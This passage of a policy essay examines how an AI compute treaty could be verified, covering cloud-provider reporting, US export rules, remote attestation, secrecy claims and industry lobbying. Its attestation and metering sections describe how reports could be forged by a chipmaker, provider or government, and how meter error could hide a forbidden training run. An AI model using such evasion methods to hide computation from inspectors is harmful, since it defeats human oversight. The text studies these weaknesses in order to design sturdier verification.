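Microsoft's filing was only partly a retreat from its blueprint. The blueprint was aimed at the few developers of the most capable models, while the 2024 proposal covered foreign customers in general, most of whom would never train a large model. The commercial effects also differed, because licensing would have pushed AI developers towards approved data centres like Microsoft's, whereas identity checks gave foreign customers a reason to leave.

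Under a treaty, Amazon's objection would be much weaker if foreign clouds and privately owned data centres had to follow the same rules, because customers would have fewer alternatives. The trust objection would be stronger, since a customer who dislikes sharing its details with the US government would probably object even more to sharing them with the Chinese government.

The government had not finalised the proposal when Biden left office. The AI reports depended on Biden's 2023 order, so they lost their basis when Trump revoked it. But the identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in his first term, in January 2021.

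### Trusted operators

Governments can also offer cloud companies easier access to chips in return for security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let the agency approve foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive advanced chips more quickly and reliably. Suppliers would not have to apply for a licence for every shipment to an approved operator.

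In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, made such approvals part of a worldwide licensing system in the last days of the Biden administration. Approved operators would have had to meet baseline security requirements from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that chip and AI executives objected to the rule because they thought it would hold back development.

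The executives were criticizing the whole system of limits on where companies could send chips. A cloud company could consistently dislike those limits and still want trusted status if the rule took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether operators would have met the security requirements or how carefully officials would have checked.

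The bargain is a good model for a treaty because it gives cloud companies a trusted status they can lose. But officials may hesitate to withdraw that status once a company has built its business around it, especially if the company runs a large part of a country's computing.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security decided that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This left a gap in American export controls for years, because a Chinese company that could not buy a particular American chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia.

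The gap narrowed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Operators must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

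The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 38 days. The rule may make it difficult for a Chinese company to train a leading model abroad, but a developer could stay well within the limit and still break a strict treaty.

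Operators have to add up capacity across sites only if the sites are "linked", meaning a network lets them work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. It also suggests that the industry comment on the threshold and how sites are added together, which cloud companies can do until 19 January 2027. This is ordinary legal advice, and it covers the parts of the rule where a small change in wording would matter most.

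The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what an online shop displays. To apply this exemption, an operator has to know something about what its customer is computing. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. To catch this, the operator would have to subject a valuable client to the kind of workload checks that Heim's team described.

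American cloud companies received one clear advantage. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is based in the United States and the shipments are reported. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud can, although both face the same limits on Chinese customers. Because the exemption depends on where a company is based, an American firm does not have to show that its checks are any better.

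Under another American rule, from January 2026, Chinese buyers of certain permitted chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. A buyer might do this honestly to protect its supply of chips. But if the Chinese government wanted one of those parties to have access, the buyer would find it hard to refuse.

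| Duty | How cloud companies or their associations responded |
|---|---|
| Licences for AI data centres | Microsoft proposed them in 2023 |
| Reports of large training runs | Microsoft suggested them; BSA wanted a very high threshold; the associations' joint letter warned of lost trust |
| Identity checks on foreign customers | Amazon, Microsoft and several associations objected to the 2024 version |
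| Security standards in return for trusted status | AI and chip executives opposed the wider export rule |
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | Comments are open until January 2027 |

On this evidence, cloud companies prefer duties that concern only a few very large customers and rely on security they already sell. They resist collecting information about many ordinary customers. This preference is partly self-interested, but it also makes sense for verification, because information about a customer with one server is of little use to a treaty inspector.

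### How remote attestation works

Anyone who relies on billing records has to trust the company that keeps them. In remote attestation, by contrast, the hardware signs the report, in a process that usually has five steps.

1. The chipmaker puts a secret key inside each chip and signs a certificate that links the matching public key to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program measures the software before running it. It does this by calculating a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software.
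3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number and the hash with its secret key. The random number stops the operator from sending an old, honest answer again.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, to confirm that it came from a genuine chip.
5. The verifier compares the hash with a list of hashes for approved software.

If everything matches, the verifier knows what software the chip loaded but not what the customer did with it, because the same standard software can run a small, legal training job or a huge, forbidden one. To check a training limit, the verifier would need the approved software to include a program that records the chip's work and signs the record. Baker and colleagues describe a version of this in which chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis.

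The verifier has to trust the chipmaker at nearly every step. A dishonest chipmaker could keep copies of the secret keys, sign a certificate for a "chip" that exists only as a computer program, design the chip to report a false hash, or put software with a hidden flaw on the approved list. Verifiers who use the chipmaker's online service for the last two verification steps depend on it even more, because they receive only its verdict.

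### Could a foreign inspector rely on it?

Cloud companies already sell attestation, but they designed it for customers who can trust more of the parties involved than a treaty inspector could. A bank that rents computing from Microsoft may worry that a Microsoft employee will look at its data, but it can usually assume that the chipmaker is honest and that nobody is conspiring to deceive it. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to consider that the cloud company, the chipmaker and the US government might be working together.

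Current products differ in how many companies would have to cooperate to fake a report. Amazon designs security hardware for its own servers, runs the data centres and signs the certificates, so it could do this alone. Google is in a similar position with the chips it designs. When Microsoft rents out Nvidia chips, Nvidia vouches for the chip, which makes it harder for Microsoft to cheat alone. This separation helps if a company is hiding something from its own government, but much less if the government itself is cheating, because it might be able to pressure both companies.

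So none of these products could satisfy a foreign inspector by itself. Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe security challenge for checks built into chips. They propose research into scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the published design. They also want the chip's security components to use open-source designs that experts from both sides have examined.

Inspectors could scan a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If someone had altered 2% of the chips at a site, a sample of 150 would contain at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. Detailed scanning usually destroys the chip, so with chips at $30,000 each, the sample would cost $4.5 million, which is affordable for a treaty. This calculation assumes that the scan reliably reveals the alteration, which researchers have yet to show for chips this complex.

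Even a perfect scan could not reveal whether the maker had kept copies of the secret keys. To address that, the two governments might each add their own key after manufacture and accept only reports that carry both signatures. They could also rely less on the chip and use separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted.

Existing attestation could still be a useful supplement. A cheat who can forge a chip's report also has to make it match the billing records, the site's power use and what inspectors find. Each additional record makes a mistake more likely, though the effect is smaller if one company supplies all of them.

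### Should providers run the checks?

There is a strong practical case for basing compliance on cloud providers' own systems. The providers already have the records and engineers, and they can spread the cost of checking over many chips. They can also reveal less about their customers by answering a question such as "did anyone use more than 10^24 operations?" without handing over every customer's logs. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators summary data on request and keeping detailed records confidential unless an investigation requires them.

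The obvious objection is that providers would be policing their best clients. Cutting off a developer that rents 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost a provider about $34 million a week in revenue. Amazon and Google have an additional conflict of interest over Anthropic, because they have invested in it as well as renting it chips. Google might also be tempted to use a compliance investigation as a pretext to look at a competitor's work.

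Providers should therefore keep the records but not interpret them. An independent auditor could choose which records to examine, and a regulator could decide whether to cut a customer off. Baker and colleagues also suggest that any tool that can enforce rules as well as check compliance should need approval from several parties before it is used. That would be slower, but it would protect customers from misuse by a provider or government.

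Provider-run checks also work badly for companies that own their chips. When Microsoft bills OpenAI, OpenAI does not want to be overcharged and Microsoft does not want to undercharge, so both have a reason to check the total. When Google trains its own model on its own chips, there is no customer to check the record. Heim's team would treat such a company as a provider to itself, so that it could not escape the rules by calling the work internal. That would close the legal gap, but the evidence would still be weaker, so inspectors should visit these sites more often and re-run more of their jobs.

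A developer might also spread its work over several clouds. If it divided a run of 10^24 operations equally between five providers, each would see only 2 × 10^23 and might have nothing to report. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard way so that someone can add up the totals. Under a treaty, a public body should probably do this, because cloud companies would otherwise have to share customer details with each other.

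Standard formats would also reduce lock-in. If a treaty accepted only Microsoft's compliance reports, a developer that wanted to leave Microsoft would have to be approved again elsewhere, and negotiators would find it hard to replace the system later. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, already has a general design for remote attestation in which the verifier need not be the chipmaker. A treaty could require any approved system to produce reports that outside verifiers can read, and let independent laboratories certify the systems.

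Small cloud companies have the most to fear from compliance rules. The i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, submitted about 40 pages on the know-your-customer proposal in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Heim and colleagues, however, expect their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it targets customers who spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on computing.

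That is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26 operations. But renting the chips for a run of 10^24 operations would cost only about $1.4 million, and many small clouds could host one, so a strict treaty would have to cover them. Governments could publish the requirements early and pay for a shared checking service, so that small companies could stay in business without building their own service or renting space from a hyperscaler.

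## When do companies claim more secrecy than they need?

A cloud provider that keeps records for a treaty can say that some of them are too secret to show. It may be right, because leaks could seriously harm AI companies. But companies sometimes claim secrecy for information that is already public, that no competitor would pay for, or that inspectors could see with little risk of a leak. Doing this to limit what overseers see is called strategic overclaiming.

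A developer is overclaiming if it calls the number of chips at a site a trade secret after announcing that number in a press release. If its lawyers stamp "confidential" on 40,000 pages because sorting them would take weeks, it is being honestly cautious and will probably give way when someone asks about a particular page. If it refuses to hand over the training code for its best model, it probably has a real secret. These refusals can look identical in a law firm's letter, and inspectors cannot see the motives behind them, so they should examine the information itself.

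### Why overclaiming pays

A company can often claim secrecy just by ticking a box on a form. An overseer who doubts the claim has to find out what competitors already know, what the information is worth and how carefully the company guards it, and the company holds most of the evidence.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Hiding a set of usage records is worth $200,000 to a company because the records would prompt awkward questions. Preparing a secrecy claim costs $1,000. The records contain no real secrets, and any reviewer who looks at the claim will reject it. The table shows the company's expected gain from claiming secrecy anyway.

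| Chance of review | No penalty | $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $197,000 | $187,000 |
| 25% | $149,000 | −$101,000 |
| 90% | $19,000 | −$881,000 |

Without a penalty, the claim is worth making even if reviewers check nine in ten claims, because a company whose claim is rejected only has to hand over what it would have handed over anyway. A penalty of about $600,000 makes this claim unprofitable if reviewers check a quarter of claims, but the penalty has to be almost $20 million if they check 1%.

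Large penalties can also deter honest companies from protecting real secrets. Suppose reviewers check a quarter of claims, wrongly reject one honest claim in ten, and fine the company $1 million for each rejected claim. A company trying to protect a minor secret worth $20,000 would then face an expected penalty of $25,000. It would be fairer to penalise only claims that the company should have known were false. If an inspectorate cannot issue fines, it could instead review all of a company's claims for two years after catching it claiming too much secrecy.

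Claiming too much secrecy is especially harmful under a treaty because it makes violators harder to spot. If every developer refuses to show its usage logs, one hiding a forbidden training run can refuse too without looking suspicious.

### Secrecy claims under American chemical law

The best-measured precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which requires American companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they make a new chemical. Companies can mark their submissions as confidential business information, and for decades the EPA generally could not share them even with state health officials.

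In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of these notices contained information the company claimed was confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, because it lacked the staff to challenge more. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged.

The EPA chose claims it already suspected, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about the rest. A 1992 EPA study found extensive problems with inappropriate claims, but the agency did not know how many there were. In 2013 GAO's *Chemical Regulation* still described the share of justified claims as unknown, because the EPA did not routinely challenge claims.

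Companies appear to have noticed the lack of scrutiny. *Decades of Out of Control CBI*, by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, summarises a report that found a "learning curve", in which companies claimed secrecy more often as they discovered that little or nothing happened when they overclaimed, even for information that the law plainly did not protect. EDF wants more disclosure, but its account fits what one would expect when claims are easy to make and rarely reviewed.

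The secrecy caused practical problems. When Illinois regulators got access to some of the data for a study, they found toxic substances that belonged in emergency plans. They also found companies that seemed to have given the EPA information they had failed to report to the state.

Yet chemical companies told GAO they would accept sharing the data with states, given safeguards, and would not mind having to renew their secrecy claims after five years or more. They admitted that some information becomes less sensitive with time, to the point of no longer being sensitive. This suggests that many of the claims came from habit and caution rather than strategy, and that governments could have asked for much more openness with little resistance.

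Since Congress changed the law in 2016, companies have had to justify most secrecy claims when they make them. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, the agency has 90 days to review all claims to hide the identity of a chemical already on sale, and at least a quarter of most other claims. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension.

The reform had little visible effect at first. Schwarz and Denison (2018), who worked for EDF, requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals and found that the EPA was widely failing to make companies justify their claims. Denison later noted that the agency took three and a half years to release its first decisions. The early decisions also favoured companies. Of the cases received up to June 2019, the EPA had decided 562 and rejected some or all of the claims in only 39, or 7%, according to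 National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*.

By April 2025, the EPA had decided 10,693 cases and rejected some or all of the confidentiality claims in 4,210 of them (39%). Some companies had also given up claims earlier. In 2020, after making them justify claims in their 2016 reports, the EPA (2020) published production volumes that it had previously kept confidential.

The published totals don't include the reasons for rejection, so the 39% may include claims that failed because the company forgot to include a justification, and it can't be treated as a rate of strategic overclaiming. Since 2021, the EPA has also usually counted one submission covering several chemicals as several cases, so a single bad filing can produce many rejections. Still, GAO could not say in 2013 how many claims were justified, and the totals now suggest that a large minority fail review.

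Reviewing claims takes staff and working computers. In April 2025 the EPA had 7,364 cases still under review, despite the 90-day rule, and IT problems had delayed decisions the year before. Expiry dates make much less work for the agency because claims lapse unless companies act to keep them. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* gave June 2026 as the first expiry date, and Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency expected the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027.

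Ten years of protection would be far too long for most AI secrets. A developer's training methods might deserve two or three years, because competitors would probably have matched or overtaken them by then.

### What counts as confidential after Argus Leader

The Supreme Court made secrecy easier to claim in another part of American law, the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the government withhold confidential commercial information. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had used the act to ask how much money individual grocery shops received through food stamps. Courts had previously limited the exemption to information whose release would probably cause substantial harm to a company's competitive position, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Broadens FOIA Exemption 4 for 'Confidential' Materials* (2019).

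In June 2019 the Court dropped that requirement by six votes to three. Under the new rule, as described in SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. According to Fenster's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption*, the dissenting justices objected that removing the harm test went against the act's purpose of broad disclosure.

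A company used to have to show that publication would hurt it, but now it mainly has to show that it keeps the information private. It can do that by telling its staff that everything is confidential. (Harm has not disappeared entirely from the law, because a 2016 amendment tells agencies to withhold documents only when they can foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects.)

The ruling would not keep treaty inspectors out, because it concerns what the public can get from the government, not what the government can demand from companies. It might help inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests some companies may be more willing to give officials information that is less likely to become public. But journalists and researchers would find it harder to check whether the officials had done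 their job.

A treaty should broadly define what inspectors must keep confidential, but narrowly define what companies can refuse to show them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex already uses a broad definition for information that inspectors collect. The Court's definition is too broad for deciding what companies can withhold, since a secretive developer could use it to hide almost everything.

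### xAI and California's training-data law

The most revealing AI dispute is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training data law. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was and whether the developer cleaned it.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that a model is only as good as its data, and that rivals who learned xAI's sources would immediately go and get the same ones. The company claims trade secrets in the sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods. It says consumers care how well a model works, not what it trained on, so only competitors would benefit from the summary. It also argues that the law takes its property without compensation and forces it to speak, both of which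 the Constitution restricts.

xAI described its precautions in detail. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, and they can open only the datasets they need, for as long as they need them. A company policy treats every part of the development process as secret. But a trade secret must also be valuable because others do not know it, and xAI was much vaguer about that. One of its main illustrations was a hypothetical developer that trained a legal AI on documents from Justia, a free public website, as well as on the courts' own sites. Most competitors could think of Justia without any help from xAI.

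On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not shown that its own were. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data but had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

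American courts let companies file sensitive evidence under seal, so a company can describe a secret in a lawsuit without making it public. xAI pointed out that judges protect training data in other lawsuits, citing one that authors brought against OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI agreed to let the authors' side inspect its training data on a secured computer with no internet connection. This supports xAI's view that the data is sensitive, but it also shows that a company can let its opponents examine such data under controlled conditions.

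xAI has a better argument about the law's vagueness. The company published a short summary in December 2025 that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets, but California would not promise to accept it. The law's list of 12 topics is not exhaustive, so a developer cannot be sure how much detail is enough. When the case reached an appeals court in November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A treaty should avoid this problem by listing exactly what companies must declare. Open-ended demands give even honest companies a reason to claim too much secrecy.

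Other developers have found the law less threatening. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) says Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. Popular AI describes OpenAI's summary as naming broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. A competitor could have guessed nearly all of that, so the summary probably did OpenAI little harm, but the public also learned very little from it. According to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a group of 28 scholars and organisations argued in a court brief that xAI, too, had complied without apparent harm.

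The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime. xAI could still win, since Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that its free-speech argument would succeed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear such a ruling would endanger other disclosure laws. A treaty would be safer from such a challenge if companies reported confidentially to inspectors, because Judge Bernal distinguished between making a company inform the public directly and making it report to the government.

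### Europe's data summaries and redacted safety documents

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

AI companies argued that a detailed list would show competitors which data was worth collecting. Authors, publishers and other copyright holders wanted enough detail to find out whether a developer had used their work. The Commission's form is a compromise. Large developers list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much content they took, and give the size of their data in very broad ranges. They can describe privately licensed data in general terms.

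The companies' case against this version is weak, because any competitor that scrapes the web will find most of the same large websites. Developers have much more reason to keep an unusual private archive secret, and the form does not make them describe it in detail. Copyright holders have a stronger complaint, because a photographer whose small website falls outside the top 10% can't tell from the list whether it was scraped.

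California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers have good reason to redact some details from test reports, such as how someone got past a model's safeguards or which step in making a pathogen the model helped with. But a redaction could equally hide an embarrassing result, and readers have no way to tell which kind of information was removed.

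The obvious solution is to have someone independent read the full version. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do this, but they would need to be free to say publicly that a redaction went too far. Under a treaty, inspectors could compare a sample of redacted pages with the originals at the company's offices. They could check many pages quickly, because deciding whether a paragraph contains dangerous instructions usually takes much less time than deciding whether a dataset is unique.

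### Trade agreements that protect source code

Several trade agreements stop governments from demanding companies' source code, the human-readable instructions in a program. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, a member cannot require another member's companies to give access to their source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using their software. The United States and Japan agreed on a similar clause in 2019. The CPTPP, a trade pact mainly among Pacific countries, has a narrower clause that covers only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure.

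Software companies wanted this protection because they reasonably feared that governments, especially China's, would demand their code and pass it to local competitors. Critics replied that the clauses could also stop regulators from checking software for discrimination or safety faults. In October 2023 the American government withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

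The North American agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts, which can demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A separate article lets members take measures they consider necessary to protect their essential security or to meet their obligations on international peace and security.

These clauses are unlikely to obstruct a verification treaty. They leave each government free to inspect its own companies, which is how most treaty inspections would begin. They also restrict the conditions that governments place on selling or using software, whereas a training limit would apply to work in the developer's data centre before there is a product to sell. The United States and China also have no such clause with each other.

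Companies could still find grounds to object. Suppose Canada allowed the sale of American models only if treaty inspectors had read the training code. A developer could argue that a rule covering every model was not a "specific" inspection, and that international inspectors were not a regulator belonging to a member country. The developer could not normally bring the case itself, so it would have to persuade the American government to do so. Negotiators could prevent the dispute by adding one sentence to the AI treaty saying that it overrides earlier trade agreements between its members.

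It is also unclear whether the clauses cover model weights. Weights are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by a person, so they probably do not count as source code. But a company might call them an algorithm, which would give it another reason to refuse access. The AI treaty should mention weights by name.

### How inspectors could test a claim

An inspectorate could ask a company to answer four questions in writing about each item it wants to withhold. The table applies the questions to three items that inspectors would probably request from a frontier developer.

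| | Number of chips at a large site | Total computation in a training run | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders already work it out? | Often | Roughly | Only the standard parts |
| What could a named competitor do with it? | Very little | Judge how efficient the developer is | Copy its methods |
| Who else already has it? | Chip supplier, often the cloud provider | The cloud provider can estimate it | Usually nobody |
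| Would less revealing evidence do? | No, inspectors need an exact count | Sometimes, a range is enough | Often, tests in a sealed room would do |
| Likely decision | Reject the claim | Accept it against publication only | Accept it for most custom code, but require tests |

To answer the second question, a company must name a competitor, because general statements about rivals are too easy to write. xAI's motion contained plenty of them. If a developer writes that Google could save six months of work by using the developer's cleaning method, an expert can at least check whether Google already does something similar.

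AI companies usually couldn't credibly claim that their number of chips is secret, because they often advertise the size of their data centres. xAI, for example, announced that its site in Memphis had 100,000 Nvidia chips. A developer could still reasonably ask inspectors not to publish its chip orders for next year, since competitors might infer from them when it planned to train its next model. Inspectors should also keep the exact position of each rack confidential, since it could help a saboteur.

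It is less clear whether companies need to keep total training computation secret. Meta published the figure for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI had withheld the figure for GPT-4 the year before, citing competition and safety. A competitor that knew the exact figure could compare it with the model's performance to judge how efficient the developer's methods were, but would not learn how they worked.

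That is a reason not to publish the total, but a poor one for hiding it from inspectors who already have the cloud provider's bill. At the chip speed assumed earlier, inspectors could estimate from a bill for 700,000 H100-hours that the run used about 10^24 operations. The estimate could be off by a factor of two if the developer used its chips unusually well or badly. Inspectors would need the exact figure if the estimate was close to the treaty's limit, but could accept a range if it was far below.

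Training code deserves the most protection. But no developer writes all of its own code, and a secrecy claim covering the whole codebase would include a lot of free software that anyone can download. The developer should have to mark the files it considers secret and hand over the rest. To check the secret files, inspectors could re-run part of a job in a sealed room and receive only the result.

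Inspectors could re-run a job to establish whether the code matched the declared training run. But to establish whether a team was doing banned research, they would have to understand what the code was for, so somebody would have to read at least some of it. Experts from a third country could do this at the developer's offices, without taking copies, and report only whether they had found a violation. If a developer rejected every version of this arrangement, the other side would have to take its word, which verification is supposed to make unnecessary.

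Inspectors also cannot wait 90 days for each decision, as the EPA is allowed to, because a forbidden training run may take only days. A company that wanted to delete evidence could use a long dispute over trade secrets to gain time. Inspectors should be able to seal the disputed records on the day the company makes its claim, for example by storing an encrypted copy on site that neither side can open or change alone. The company would keep its secret during the dispute but would gain nothing by prolonging it.

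## How do companies influence the rules?

Officials would write the rules long before the first inspection, and those rules would determine how quickly inspectors can seal disputed records and who decides whether a claimed secret is real. Companies can influence such rules in many ways, from shaping the research that officials read to making voluntary promises that can make a law seem unnecessary. Some of this influence is useful. For example, the chemical industry's advice helped make inspections of its plants workable.

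### What policy experts have noticed

The best evidence on which channels matter in AI comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It reports 17 anonymous interviews from January and February 2024 with experts, most of them American, from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI at the time.

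| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
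| Deliberate delay | 1 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the fear that dominates public debate, that companies will use rules against their competitors. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how much it changed any rule. The sample was small and not random, and Wei's team did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. They also left out ways industry influence might benefit the public. The low ranking for donations is probably out of date, because AI companies and investors have since put far more money into elections.

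A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used public evidence instead. The researchers searched news coverage of large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are easier to check than anonymous interviews, but most private meetings go unreported.

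### Before anyone drafts a rule

Negotiators can choose only among checks that somebody has developed, so research funding can affect a treaty years in advance. If companies paid to develop sealed testing rooms but not ways to audit research teams, negotiators might find the rooms ready and the audits impractical, even if nobody had acted in bad faith. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. The fund focused on testing models for dangerous abilities, which is valuable but does little to show what a data centre is computing.

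Companies can use private briefings to change a rule's definitions and thresholds. In a paper sent to European officials in 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. *Time* magazine published the paper in June 2023, when Sam Altman was already publicly calling for AI regulation. OpenAI may have been right about GPT-3, but its critics could not respond to the paper until they had seen it. In treaty talks, a company might use a similar briefing to persuade officials to raise the limit on training runs from 10^24 operations to 10^26, which would exempt nearly every developer.

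An expert told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023.

### While officials work out the details

Trade associations can make a check look impossible by presenting one company's objection as the view of a whole industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association called location checks potentially infeasible after Nvidia had built software that did part of the checking. One of Wei's interviewees considered "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. Two others thought larger companies had more control over associations' decisions.

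Companies can use consultation replies to propose a different bargain from the one on offer. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing. In a treaty consultation, companies could similarly offer to share test results if governments dropped their demand for site visits.

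OpenAI later changed its approach. On 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law that would build on recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Altman met congressional leaders the same week. The blueprint came a day after a presidential order on AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill, so OpenAI offered detailed text when officials needed it.

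Technical standards bodies could decide whether a treaty works. Suppose a standard lets the meters at a site with 10,000 H100s be wrong by 5%. The site's operator could then hide up to 360,000 chip-hours a month and complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about two months. If the standard allowed an error of only 1%, the same run would take almost ten months. A company could argue for the looser standard on grounds of cost, and because standards bodies get little public attention, few outsiders would notice how much hidden computing it allowed.

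Companies are well placed to win such arguments because they can afford to send engineers to years of meetings. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 members of the main European committee writing standards for the AI Act worked for companies or consultancies. One of Wei's interviewees suspected some companies of deliberately slowing standards work.

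Seats on delegations and advisory groups would let companies influence practical matters such as how much notice inspectors give. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It also included academics and civil rights leaders, who could challenge the executives. A treaty delegation would need people who were just as independent and who also understood data centres, but most people with that expertise currently work for the companies.

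### Lobbying budgets and campaign money

In federal filings for 2025, the last full year available, Nvidia reported spending almost $5 million on lobbying, up from $640,000 the year before. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft each reported between $9 million and $20 million. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, including taxes and competition law, so they overstate what the larger companies spent on AI. They also leave out research grants, advertising and most of what a company pays its trade associations.

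Nvidia spent roughly the price of 160 H100s on lobbying. Lobbying costs little compared with what verification might cost or earn a company, so small lobbying budgets are weak evidence of how hard companies would fight a treaty.

Campaign money could affect whether a treaty takes effect. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one. Congress would also have to pass a law admitting inspectors and approve funding each year for the officials who work with them.

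The AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one light national law in place of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set aside $65 million for its own committees, which focus on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. These figures predate the main election campaign, so the final totals will be higher.

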